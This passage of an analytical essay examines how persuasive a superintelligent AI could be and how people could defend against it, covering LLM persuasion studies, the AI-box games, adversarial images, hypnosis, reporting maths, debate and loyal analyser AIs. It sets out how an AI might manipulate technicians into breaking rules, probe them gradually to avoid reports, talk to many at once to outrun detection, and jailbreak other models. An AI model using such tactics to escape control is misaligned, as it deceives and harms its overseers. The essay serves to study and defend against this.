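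Current models are poor at playing the listener. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and mark any reply that changes it. Eight language models played the original poster and judged whether each reply would change that person's view. They were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Their agreement with the real posters ranged from 0.08 to 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This scale is not quite a correlation, but it is close enough that the last column of the table is a reasonable guess for GPT-5.5, the best of the eight models.

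Some of these errors are unavoidable, because a stranger's reaction to one reply depends partly on chance. But others were systematic. Replies that brought in new material did better with people and worse with the models, which preferred replies that stayed close to the original post. The models also agreed with each other considerably more than with people, so an AI that rehearsed on several of them would get much the same wrong feedback from each.

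A simulated listener can also be too easy to persuade. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had people report their belief after every message from GPT-5. About half hardly changed their belief. The rest changed it a lot early on, then drifted part of the way back. When an ordinary language model played the listener, even a naive persuader could sway it too easily, and swapping one simulated listener for another changed which AI persuader ranked first. The researchers then built a listener that explicitly tracks a set of connected beliefs. It scored 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real people and about 65 for the ordinary model. However, another language model gave those scores, so people still need to check the improvement.

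A chess program can become superhuman by playing against itself because its copy follows the same rules as any other opponent. But a persuader that practises on a copy of itself learns what works on language models. Developers already train persuaders on simulated users, as in *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025), where one of the tasks was asking for donations to charity. Three annotators checked the simulated user by trying to tell its conversations from those of real people. This tests whether the simulated user sounds human, but one that does could still give in to arguments that no human would accept.

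### What it costs to learn from real people

Training on real people would avoid this problem, but it is slow and expensive. Suppose changes of opinion vary from person to person with a standard deviation of 20 points. A developer would then need about 6,300 conversations with each of two versions of a persuader to have an 80% chance of detecting that one beats the other by one point. If each conversation lasts 14 minutes and the developer pays participants £12 an hour, a single comparison costs about £35,000, and training a model takes a very large number of comparisons.

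The claim that nobody can collect enough feedback seems wrong for opinions and purchases. Cost is a much weaker obstacle for a company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users. Those users hold enough conversations within minutes, and some of them say outright that the chatbot changed their mind. A company that earned a commission on sales would have an even clearer signal. In either case, the company would have to decide to use its customers in this way.

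The claim holds up much better for rare and serious acts. If one method gets a technician to break a rule 0.1% of the time and another does so 0.2% of the time, it takes over 23,000 attempts with each method to tell them apart reliably. An AI could hardly make that many attempts without anyone noticing. It would have to learn from harmless requests and rely on the lessons carrying over. The petition experiments suggest they may not, since the methods that changed the most opinions were not the ones that got the most signatures.

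An AI may not need a detailed model of its listener to be persuasive. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore and Cooper, 2026) tested whether persuaders could get a target to choose one of three policy proposals by deciding which information to reveal. When the target was a bot that made only rational inferences, persuaders had to work out what it knew and wanted, which humans did moderately well. When the targets were real people, OpenAI's model o3 did better than the human persuaders, and Moore and Cooper think it relied on rhetoric rather than careful reasoning about the other person's mind. Sceptics can conclude that modelling the listener matters less than people assume, but the result also means that today's persuaders have hardly begun to use this ability, which might be one of a superintelligence's main advantages.

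### The AI-box games

Long before any of these experiments, Yudkowsky tried to show what a superintelligence could do by playing one himself. In his AI-box game, one person plays an AI locked in a computer, and another plays the gatekeeper, who can let it out. They talk by text for at least two hours. Under the rules he wrote after the first two games, the AI player can't offer real money or make real threats, and the gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly, so tricking her into typing the words doesn't count. She can refuse for any reason or none, and can drop out of character, but she has to keep talking and can't consult her friends. The AI player decides the result of any test she runs within the story. If she asks for a cure for cancer, he can say the AI has handed one over and it works.

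Yudkowsky won the first two games, in March and July 2002, for stakes of $10 and $20. His *Shut up and do the impossible!* describes three more, which he played after people started offering him thousands of dollars. He won the first and lost the other two, then stopped because he disliked who he became when he started to lose.

Three wins in five games are consistent with a long-run win rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Some readers noticed that he won both games with small stakes but only one of the three with large stakes, and suggested that people resist better when they have something to lose. That may be true, but even if stakes made no difference, three wins in five games would include both small-stakes games 30% of the time.

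The larger problem is that neither player may reveal what they said. Yudkowsky had a good reason for this rule, since people who read the winning argument would say that it wouldn't have worked on them and go on believing that nothing would. But the rule also prevents anyone from finding out whether the argument would work outside the game. A gatekeeper might release the AI because she thinks a surprising result will make people take the danger seriously, a reason that a real technician wouldn't have. One gatekeeper who let Yudkowsky out wrote later that he still favoured keeping real AIs in boxes. Yudkowsky says that he used no clever trick, didn't bribe the other player and kept to the spirit of the experiment, but he too calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

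Other people have since played with mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports playing once as the gatekeeper and once as the AI. He then changed Yudkowsky's rules because he found them lacking. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes another release. Nobody keeps a full list of games, and a gatekeeper who says no for two hours has less to write about, so published accounts probably overrepresent releases.

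Sceptics can't infer much from the games either. The "AI" was a human with a couple of hours, no record of good advice and no real disaster to point to, so his defeats are almost no evidence about a superintelligence. The games do show that people are poor judges of their own resistance. Yudkowsky's second opponent knew that the first had given in and still couldn't imagine anything that would persuade him, but he too let the AI out. When we can't think of an argument that would change our mind, we have learned only that we didn't find one. The technician's confidence that she would refuse is therefore weak evidence that the audience limit is low.

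### A persuader that can choose

These arguments all concern how well an AI could persuade a given person. *slightly super persuasion will do* argues that the human maximum matters less when an AI can choose its targets, because it needs to persuade only a few of them. The essay expects the AI to look for people who want something it can offer, such as love, religious awe, adventure or feeling cleverer than others. If adults prove too stubborn, it could start with children, as religions have always done.

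The essay cites "AI psychosis" as proof that some adults are already susceptible to AI persuasion. The hospital records give that claim limited support. In most of the Vanderbilt cases, the chatbot strengthened ideas that were already distorted, and none of the patients was carrying out a chatbot's plan. People in that state would also be unreliable agents. A commenter on the essay described a more practical scheme in which several talented people grow attached to a likeable AI and trust each other through it. Five slightly above-average people with different skills could then achieve a lot together. But the commenter also noticed that young engineers, whom the scheme would need most, seem unusually resistant to becoming attached to a chatbot.

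When an AI needs someone with particular power or access, the people who are easiest to persuade are seldom the ones who have it. Suppose that one person in 1,000 would agree to a harmful request, but only 50 people in the world could carry it out. The chance that at least one of those 50 would agree is about 5%. The AI could also approach the people around them. If each of the 50 has 20 close friends and colleagues, that adds 1,000 people. If each of those has a 0.1% chance of agreeing to help and then a 10% chance of persuading the person they know, the chance of success by this route is still only about 10%.

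According to the essay, the heads of AI companies would be the first and most obvious targets. They tend to expect AI to turn out well, and people are biased towards things they have helped to create. A company under its own AI's influence would also give that AI enormous reach, because the company's models write code that runs almost everywhere and talk to almost a billion people. This is a serious concern, and the example of the politician's adviser shows how it might happen gradually. But a chief executive can't secretly put spyware into a product alone. Engineers have to write it or fail to notice it, so the AI would have to persuade or deceive them too.

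Human proxies also have aims of their own. In 1917 the German government helped Lenin travel home to Russia, hoping that he would take the country out of the war. He did so within a year, but his party then encouraged revolution in Germany. Germany had chosen its proxy well but couldn't control him. The essay suggests that modern surveillance would help a future dictator keep subordinates in line, but an AI would still have to control the dictator.

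### What a report does to the odds

When many people have the access an AI needs, even a small chance of persuading each one adds up. An AI that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of persuading any given technician, and can approach 5,000 of them independently, has a 99% chance (1 − 0.999^5000) of persuading at least one.

Now suppose that each refusal has a 1% chance of leading to a report that ends the whole effort. Let s be the chance that an approach succeeds and r the chance that a refusal leads to such a report. The AI succeeds before the first report with a probability of

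s / (s + (1 − s) × r).

With s = 0.1% and r = 1%, this is about 9%. The effort lasts only 91 approaches on average, so it hardly matters whether the AI could have reached 5,000 technicians or five million.

| Chance that an approach succeeds | 0.1% of refusals raise the alarm | 1% raise it | 10% raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 1% | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 5% | 98% | 84% | 34% |

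When the AI persuades few people and few of those who refuse report it, its chance of success depends almost entirely on the ratio between those two rates. If the AI becomes ten times as persuasive and people become ten times as likely to report it, its odds hardly change. If ten of every 100 people who refuse reported the AI, rather than one, its chance would fall from 9% to 1%, even though nobody had become harder to persuade. People who see through an odd approach and ignore it let the AI move on to someone else, though they may think they are doing no harm.

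The calculation assumes that a report takes effect before the next approach. A human spy has to recruit people more or less one at a time, but software could talk to 1,000 technicians at once and have a 63% chance of succeeding with at least one of them before anyone could act on the first report. Reporting therefore protects people only if someone can quickly stop the AI from holding further conversations, or if it can't hold many at once.

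It also assumes that the people who refuse have something to report. A careful AI would avoid asking outright. It might first mention that the rule about network cables seems a bit outdated, and go further only with those who agreed. The others would remember only a dull remark about cables, which would hardly justify a report. But if three technicians reported the same remark in the same week, a supervisor who saw all three reports would have good reason to investigate.

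## Could an ordinary-looking input bypass a person's judgment?

The technicians noticed the dull remark about cables and could report it, but screening would not protect them from part of a message that affected them without their noticing. A selection of true facts can mislead someone without looking odd, but it still works by giving her reasons. Some people worry that an ordinary-looking input could change what she does without giving her any reason, by exploiting a flaw in how her brain handles sights or words.

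### Pictures that fool a machine

The worry comes largely from a flaw in artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI. A network that recognises pictures takes in the brightness of every pixel and calculates a probability for each possible label. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered slightly to make the network label it wrongly. The network may give a high probability to "clock" for a picture in which a person sees an elephant with a little noise.

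Random noise of the same strength does far less harm. Suppose a picture consists of 150,000 numbers, and a small change to any of them moves the network's score for "clock" up or down by one unit. Random changes mostly cancel out, and typically move the score by about 390 units (the square root of 150,000). If someone chooses every change to push the score up, it rises by 150,000 units. Real networks are more complicated, but they too can pass every test with random noise and still fail when someone chooses the noise.

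There are two reasons to suspect that brains share this weakness. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, note that an altered picture that fools one network often fools others, even those with a different structure or different training data. They also cite a theoretical argument that anything that classifies pictures, human or machine, will have adversarial examples if it sometimes misclassifies noisy pictures, as people do. But the pictures that fool a network may not fool a brain, and nobody can inspect a brain's connections as they can a network's.

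### What altered pictures do to people

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested this on 38 people. Each picture appeared for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by patterns that cut short further processing. People then chose between two labels, such as cat and dog. The researchers had altered some pictures so that a group of ten networks would choose the wrong label. As a control, they flipped the same alteration upside down before adding it to the picture.

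People made more mistakes with the altered pictures. Veerabadran and colleagues, reporting what appears to be the same experiment, give the increase over the control as 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). In another condition, people had to choose between two wrong labels, such as "cat" and "dog" for a picture of an aeroplane altered towards "dog". They chose the intended label more than half the time, so the alteration did more than make the picture unclear. However, the alterations were large enough to notice, and typical altered pictures did not fool people who could look for as long as they liked.

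Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and used much smaller alterations. In three experiments with about 390 people each, participants saw two nearly identical versions of a picture and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat, even if the picture showed an omelette. They chose the version that the networks favoured 3 to 7 percentage points more often than the 50% expected by chance. With the smallest alteration, which changed no pixel by more than 2 steps on a 256-level brightness scale, people in one experiment chose that version 52% of the time, while a network not used to design the pictures chose it 85% of the time.

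If the alteration decided 4% of the choices and people guessed the rest, we would see a rate of 52%. There is no sign that anyone mistook the omelette for a cat. When the researchers asked people what a picture showed, they made few mistakes, even with the strongest alterations in this series.

Researchers disagree about how much human and machine vision have in common. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people can often predict how a network will label even very strange pictures. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that people's agreement with networks was weak and varied a lot between people and pictures. Agreement fell almost to chance when the researchers controlled for details such as which labels people could choose from. This criticism is less damaging to the experiments with pairs, because in one of them people gave different answers about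 the same two pictures depending on which animal or object the question named.

Networks that better model human vision produced much larger effects. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered pictures of animals using networks trained to resist tampering. They showed the pictures for a fifth of a second to people online, who picked one of nine animals. At the main setting, about 90% of answers named an animal other than the original. When the researchers tried to make people see a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Yet the altered pictures differed from the originals by less than a quarter as much as two ordinary photographs typically differ from each other.

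It is debatable whether this bypasses anyone's judgement. If a picture of a dog now contains the features of a bird, someone who answers "bird" may be describing it correctly. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) similarly reports that pictures altered by common attacks on networks often fooled people too, so the original label no longer fitted. Even so, a surprisingly small change to a picture can make people see something else in it.

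### Driving chosen neurons

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, used a neural network to design pictures that would activate particular neurons in V4, a middle stage of the monkey visual system. According to MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test*, they mapped 5 to 40 neurons at a time, and the designed pictures made the chosen neurons about 40% more active than natural pictures did. The designed pictures didn't resemble natural objects, so a person screening them would probably reject them.

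In a later experiment, reported in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) made nearly invisible changes to ordinary photographs. In three monkeys, they could strongly raise activity at a chosen recording site in a later visual area while leaving its neighbours mostly unaffected. One site that responded to the unaltered photographs with 54 to 294 spikes a second averaged 514 for the altered ones. When they aimed for a pattern of activity across about ten sites, the intended effect was roughly two and a half to five times as large as the side effects.

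This is the best evidence so far that an ordinary-looking input can have a strong hidden effect on a brain. But the experiment didn't test whether the monkeys saw or did anything differently. The researchers suggest that many patterns of brain activity may correspond to much the same perception, in which case the change may make little difference to the animal. They also say such pictures might influence brain areas further along, including the amygdala, which is involved in emotion.

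*Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* describes artificial images designed to activate computer models of the human amygdala, which is a step in that direction. A strong response in such a model only predicts a response in the brain, which is still far from changing what someone does.

### From a forced choice to a chosen action

A forced choice can reveal a very small bias because people have hardly any other reason to prefer one answer, whereas the technician has plenty of other reasons to consider. Moving from 50% to 52% multiplies the odds of a choice by about 1.08 (52/48). If a hidden nudge multiplied her odds of plugging in the cable by the same amount, a 1% chance would become about 1.08%. Even this assumes that a picture could nudge her towards an action, which none of these experiments tested.

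Small effects could matter more across a large population. Veerabadran and colleagues ask whether a subtly altered photograph could make a politician look more trustworthy, but they didn't test this.

The larger effects would be of little use to an AI trying to influence the technician. They change what a picture appears to show, but an AI that controlled the pictures on her screen could show her a false temperature without knowing anything about her brain.

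It is also unclear how this would carry over to text. Nobody would notice a 1% change to a pixel, but a word can't be changed that slightly, so a hidden trigger in a text window would have to consist of words she understands or nonsense she would find odd. Language models do have a weakness of this kind. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues found strings of text that made chatbots answer requests they would normally refuse, though nobody has found a comparable string for people. Many of the chatbot strings looked like gibberish, which fits the screening premise, but other researchers have since found more natural-sounding ones.

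### Hypnosis and subliminal messages

Hypnosis is the best-known candidate for a verbal way to bypass a person's will. A hypnotist suggests that an arm is rising by itself, and some people then feel it rise without effort. Only about 10% to 15% of people respond to most suggestions on the standard tests, and a similar share respond to almost none. Responsiveness is also stable over time. When researchers retested 50 former Stanford students after 25 years, their new scores correlated with their old ones at 0.71.

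Some of the effects replicate well. Trevor Thompson and colleagues' 2019 review of 85 controlled trials found that hypnosis reduced experimental pain by about 42% in highly suggestible people. But these people had agreed to hypnosis and presumably wanted less pain.

It is harder to test whether hypnosis can make people act against their interests. In a 1965 experiment, Martin Orne and Frederick Evans asked hypnotised people to pick up a venomous snake, take a coin out of acid and throw the acid at an assistant. Five out of six did everything they were asked, but so did all six people in a comparison group who were only pretending to be hypnotised, so the result is poor evidence for the power of hypnosis. Participants said afterwards that they had assumed, correctly, that the experimenters would keep everyone safe. The experiment is good evidence of how much people will do for someone they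 trust in a setting they consider safe.

The evidence for subliminal messages, which are too brief or faint for people to notice, is weaker. In 1957 the market researcher James Vicary claimed that flashing "Eat popcorn" on a cinema screen had raised popcorn sales by more than half. He later admitted that he had too little data to show anything. In 1991 Anthony Greenwald and colleagues tested commercial tapes with hidden messages that were supposed to improve either memory or self-esteem, and swapped the labels on some of them. The messages did not produce the improvements the makers claimed, but many listeners thought they had improved in whichever way the label promised.

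Careful laboratory studies do find small effects from words flashed too briefly to be consciously seen. Greenwald and colleagues showed in 1996 that such a word can affect how quickly people classify the next word, but the influence lasted only about a tenth of a second. Johan Karremans and colleagues reported in 2006 that flashing the name of an iced tea brand made people more likely to choose it, but only if they were thirsty.

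Larger effects on behaviour have often failed to replicate. In one famous study, people who had read words associated with old age walked away more slowly. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated it in 2012 with automatic timing and found the effect only when the experimenters expected people to slow down. The words were visible, not subliminal, but the original study had helped convince many psychologists that people are easy to steer without their knowledge.

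### Obstacles to complete control

There are four obstacles to arbitrary control, the highest level of superpersuasion, and greater intelligence would help overcome some much more than others.

An AI would first need detailed information about the brain it was trying to control. In the 2025 experiment, each monkey had two or three implants with 96 electrodes each, and the researchers recorded responses to at least 10,000 pictures to fit their model. This gave them control over about ten sites in an area with some 10 million neurons. An AI that sees only the technician's typed replies has far less information. A more intelligent AI could infer more from each reply, but it couldn't recover information that the replies don't contain. Cameras or brain sensors would help it more than greater intelligence would.

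Brains also differ. The researchers had to fit their model to each monkey's recording sites, and its accuracy varied between animals. In one simulation, they replaced the monkey with artificial neurons from their own model, and their control was still five times less precise than predicted. But some weaknesses must be widely shared, because the altered animal pictures worked on people whose brains nobody had measured. A more intelligent AI might find many more shared weaknesses, but it would still need data about the technician to exploit one peculiar to her.

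The brain's activity is also hard to predict. In the monkeys, the same picture produced a somewhat different response each time, so the researchers typically averaged the responses to about 40 showings. Small disturbances may also grow quickly. Michael London and colleagues estimated in 2010 that one extra spike in a neuron of a rat's cortex causes about 28 extra spikes in the neurons it connects to. If errors in a prediction doubled every tenth of a second, measuring the brain 1,000 times more precisely would extend the prediction by only one second, however intelligent the predictor was.

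Behaviour can be much easier to predict than neurons, though. Nearly every driver stops at a red light, whatever their individual neurons are doing. In a conversation, the AI can also adjust its approach after each reply. So unpredictable neurons make it very hard to script someone's movements, but much less hard to steer her towards a result.

The last obstacle is that text and speech carry very little information. Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated in 2019 that people speak at about 39 bits a second in languages around the world. At that rate, it would take about three days to specify whether each of 10 million neurons should be active, and the brain would have changed long before then. Intelligence can't raise this limit, but it can help to choose what to say. Picking one action out of a million takes only 20 bits, or half a second of speech. The limit therefore rules out setting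 someone's brain neuron by neuron, but a short message can still have a large effect if the brain is already disposed to respond to it, as when a shout of "Fire!" empties a building.

### How much does our ignorance show?

People who expect more from a superintelligence can reply that we wouldn't know about such inputs even if they existed. Researchers had used neural networks for decades before Christian Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples in image networks in 2013. Researchers have since been similarly surprised by human vision. They had assumed that any change of a certain size to an image would be harmless, because random changes of that size didn't affect people's answers. Gaziv and colleagues found that deliberately chosen changes of the same size altered about 90% of the answers.

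People have also tried only a tiny fraction of possible messages. All the humans who ever lived have spoken perhaps 4 × 10^19 words, while Caplan's claim about ten words covered 10^40 strings. Even if only one string in 10^15 made sense, people could have tried no more than about one in 250,000 of those. Sceptics can answer that people respond mainly to meaning and many strings mean nearly the same thing, so we can learn from past conversations about far more messages than people have spoken. This is a good answer for ordinary persuasion, but it doesn't cover a trigger that works through something other than meaning.

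At least one kind of input bypasses judgement. In December 1997, rapidly flashing colours in an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* sent more than 600 Japanese viewers to hospital, some of them with seizures. They couldn't have protected themselves by doubting what they saw. But a seizure is a breakdown of normal brain activity, and making a brain fail is probably much easier than making it carry out a particular plan.

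Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that some ordinary-looking sentence could make a healthy person act against her own judgement, and that if such a sentence exists, people would have had a 1% chance of stumbling on it by now. The fact that nobody has found one should then lower the estimate only to about 49.7%. It should also barely change the estimate of a sceptic who starts at 0.1%.

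So the absence of known examples can't settle the dispute, and each side needs another reason for its starting estimate of how likely such an input is. The experiments with pictures and video are a reason for a higher estimate, since they found a weakness that random testing had missed. No experiment has found a similar weakness for text, and the record of hypnosis and subliminal messages suggests a low estimate there.

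## Can the audience lower the limit?

The audience limit applies to a particular person, channel and length of time, and people on the receiving end can often change all three. In the earlier notation, they can shrink A, the set of messages that reach the technician and pass her screening, or lower e(m), the chance that a given message works on her. Her employer can do both without knowing how persuasive a superintelligence might be.

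### Shorter and slower messages

If AI is more persuasive than people mainly because it can write more, software that limits its output should remove some of its advantage. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, its effect fell from about 14 points to just under 10. They suggest that long, instant messages may leave readers little chance to think of objections, so the slower pace may have contributed to the drop as well as the word limit.

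A cap on each message would give less protection to the technician, who sits beside the AI all night. The AI could send her 240 replies in a shift at a rate of one 51-word reply every two minutes. The slowed-down AI made nearly two checkable claims per reply, so she would receive about 450 claims, 12 times as many as the full-speed AI made in a whole conversation. Her employer would have to cap the night's total as well as each message. Caps also work only when the audience controls the AI's software, so they would not limit an AI run by a fraudster.

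### Checking through a second channel

A telephone call to the supervisor protects the technician from forged emails, however well written, and lets her rely more on genuine warnings. Earlier, she thought one email in twenty was fake and ended up only 17% sure of a genuine warning from her supervisor. Suppose she rings him on a number she already has, and only one forgery in a hundred would get past this check. The call can't remove her 0.1% doubt about the supervisor himself, but once he confirms the warning she can be about 87% sure of it.

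Someone who checks a suspicious message through a second channel has to choose that channel herself. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong doubted an email about a secret transaction, then joined a video call with what looked like several colleagues. They were all deepfakes, and the firm lost about $25 million. Later that year a Ferrari executive got a call from someone who sounded like the chief executive. He asked the caller which book the chief executive had just recommended, and the caller hung up.

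Confirming identity wouldn't help the politician with the dishonest AI adviser. He would have to check its claims against evidence that hadn't passed through the AI, and he couldn't rely on his instincts to tell him when. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether listeners felt that it had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). A fixed rule, such as always telephoning before anyone connects the cable, avoids this problem because it applies whether or not anyone is suspicious.

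### Warnings and training

Telling people only that an AI wrote a message has made little difference to how persuasive it is. Warning them about what the AI may be trying to do looks more promising. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot that was trying to change their views. Some first read a short warning that language models can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side. The warning reduced the change in people's views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%), without significantly reducing their general trust in AI. Also telling people which side the chatbot would argue for had no measurable additional effect.

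Other warnings have done much less. According to *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), labels on a flattering chatbot changed what people thought of it but made them no less susceptible to its advice. In the shopping experiments of *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), the rate at which the AI steered people to sponsored products fell from about 61% to 55.5% with an explicit disclosure, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Perhaps a warning helps most when people already hold an opinion they want to defend, since someone who has asked for advice or a product has less reason to argue back.

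A method called inoculation trains people to resist manipulation before they encounter it, by showing them weakened examples of manipulative techniques. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) cites a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains, in which the resistance extended to arguments the training hadn't covered. The paper also describes a field experiment in which about 5.4 million YouTube users saw 90-second training videos.

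It is less clear that inoculation works in a live conversation, where manipulative replies are mixed with useful ones. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to steer them. Briefing people in advance did not significantly reduce how often they followed the manipulative recommendations. Real-time alerts from a separate monitoring program reduced the rate from 71.7% to 53.7%. Yet 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative reply, so the alerts seem to have changed people's choices without teaching them to spot manipulation. Each version of the experiment had only about 30 people. People who see such alerts regularly may also stop noticing them.

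A warning that halves each person's chance of giving in offers limited protection when a sender can approach many people. If it lowered that chance from 1% to 0.5% for each of 300 technicians, the chance that at least one gives in would fall only from 95% to 78%. Training them to report attempts can matter more. If training also raised the share of refusals that lead to an effective report from 1% to 5%, the two changes together would cut the AI's chance of succeeding before the first report from 50% to 9%.

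### Hearing two opposed advocates

A listener can also hear from a second AI that argues the other side. Researchers study this arrangement, called debate, as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Each AI has a reason to point out what the other omits.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge whether factual claims about the disease were true, before and after hearing from either one AI adviser or two opposed ones. The lone adviser argued for a randomly chosen answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a similar test on little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They arranged for about half the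 participants to start with a mistaken general belief.

| Experiment | AI advice | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Two opposed advisers | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Two opposed advisers | 41.3% | 57.6% |

In the experiment on COVID-19, when a lone AI adviser argued against a person's correct answer, it persuaded them to give up that answer about half the time. It succeeded more often against wrong answers, about three-quarters of the time. People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with one adviser and 8.6% of sessions with two.

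These results are encouraging but modest. For people sceptical about COVID-19, the advantage of two advisers over one could have been due to chance. In the later experiment, people who had heard both sides were still wrong 42% of the time. They scored about nine points higher in the end than people with one adviser, but with only 80 to 90 people in each group, that difference could also be due to chance.

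Both experiments also used the same model for each advocate, so the two sides were evenly matched. A debate might favor the wrong answer if the stronger of two AIs argued for it. Two AIs that shared the goal of getting the cable connected could also stage a disagreement about how long to leave it in.

### Several people with different advisers

An organisation can require more than one person to approve a dangerous act. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of persuading any one of three people. If they decide independently, it has a 0.1% chance of persuading all three and a 2.8% chance of persuading a majority. If all three get their facts from the same assistant, a story that convinces one will probably convince the others, and either chance could stay close to 10%.

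Carro and colleagues offer some evidence on groups, though their voters had all read the same debate. Individuals were right about 61% of the time after a debate, and groups that voted were right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. Three people who were each right 61% of the time and made independent mistakes would reach about 66% by simple majority. Much of the benefit of combining votes seems to disappear when everyone relies on the same material. Discussion did not improve accuracy, with 63.0% of people right before it and 62.2% after.

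AI judges on panels sometimes followed the majority even when it was wrong. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority switched from a right answer to a wrong one 16.5% of the time and from a wrong answer to a right one 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models from different companies, they switched from right to wrong 11.1% of the time and from wrong to right 27.8% of the time. An organisation that asks the same model for seven opinions therefore gets much less protection than it would from seven independent ones.

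### An AI that is loyal to you

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks people could use their own AI to defend themselves against a super-persuader. *AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which AI systems deceive their makers and, in one ending, kill nearly everyone by 2030. Buterin considers doom by persuasion "far from a slam-dunk" and objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve.

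He proposes a more varied information environment, so that no single source shapes what everyone believes. He also proposes AI that runs on a person's own device and is explicitly loyal to that person. The super-persuader would then have to persuade a human aided by an analyser only slightly less intelligent than itself. He cites as an early example a Taiwanese app that checks messages for rumours and suspicious links. Giving everyone such tools would take a long time, so he would start with the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the most important decisions. He says many of them already consult several AI systems.

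An analyser might not need to be as clever as the persuader. A simple program that showed the technician all 40 sensor readings would have stopped the AI from misleading her with the eight high ones. The analyser's task would be much harder if the persuader also controlled the sensors, or if nobody knew what information was missing.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, asks who would build the analysers. In his scenario's worse ending, the leading company wrongly believes it has made its AI safe, and nobody learns in time how to make an AI loyal to anyone. The only similarly capable AI belongs to a Chinese company that has been just as careless, and American leaders would have no reason to trust it. By the time anyone else could build a good enough analyser, the leading AI might already be working to undermine them. He fears that even a trustworthy AI would lose if it were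 six months behind.

In the same discussion, Tom Davidson suggested asking human experts and the AI separately for the best defences, since an AI that left out a good idea would look suspicious. Kokotajlo replied that the AI could fund many impressive projects and neglect only those that would stop it, and people would never agree that this proved bad faith. Davidson also thought one dishonest AI might report the others in return for a reward. Lukas Finnveden doubted that people would offer a big enough reward, and thought that at some point they couldn't tell which accusation to believe.

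Yudkowsky asked why nobody had already built an AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, if defensive tools are supposed to keep up with dangerous ones. Chatbots have talked people out of conspiracy theories, which partly answers his question. But those people had agreed to take part in a study, and someone with a delusion may never open the tool that could help.

The dispute depends largely on how many AI systems of similar ability exist and how independent they are. Kokotajlo accepts that slower progress would leave more room for defences. Buterin's plan is most practical while several developers have comparable models, because a person can use one company's AI to check another's. But Abram Demski pointed out in the discussion that companies train their models with similar methods and data, so the models may share faults.

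### Can a stronger AI talk a weaker one round?

A guardian that reads messages on someone's behalf is itself part of the audience, so a persuader may try to win it over. In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues, 2026), one language model tried to talk another into writing essays against the scientific or historical consensus on six topics, including the shape of the earth, the safety of vaccines and the Holocaust. Each conversation had five turns, and a third model judged whether the target had written a persuasive essay.

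Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest persuader, got an essay from the target, a large model called Qwen3.5-397B, in 40% of conversations. Grok 4.20, the weakest, got one from the same target in 5%. Larger models were not always more persuasive, since three models from the target's family, with between four billion and 397 billion parameters, all succeeded 27% or 28% of the time.

The target's training mattered more than its size. Opus succeeded in 48% of conversations with a small target, only slightly more than against the large one, which was from the same generation and a hundred times the size. Every persuader tested succeeded at least 78% of the time against an older small model. Strong persuaders were not necessarily hard to persuade, either. Opus was persuaded to write the essays more often than the other two leading models were, including in 65% of conversations with a copy of itself. *Assessing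 and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites research that found larger models harder to persuade, so size may help a target resist in some settings.

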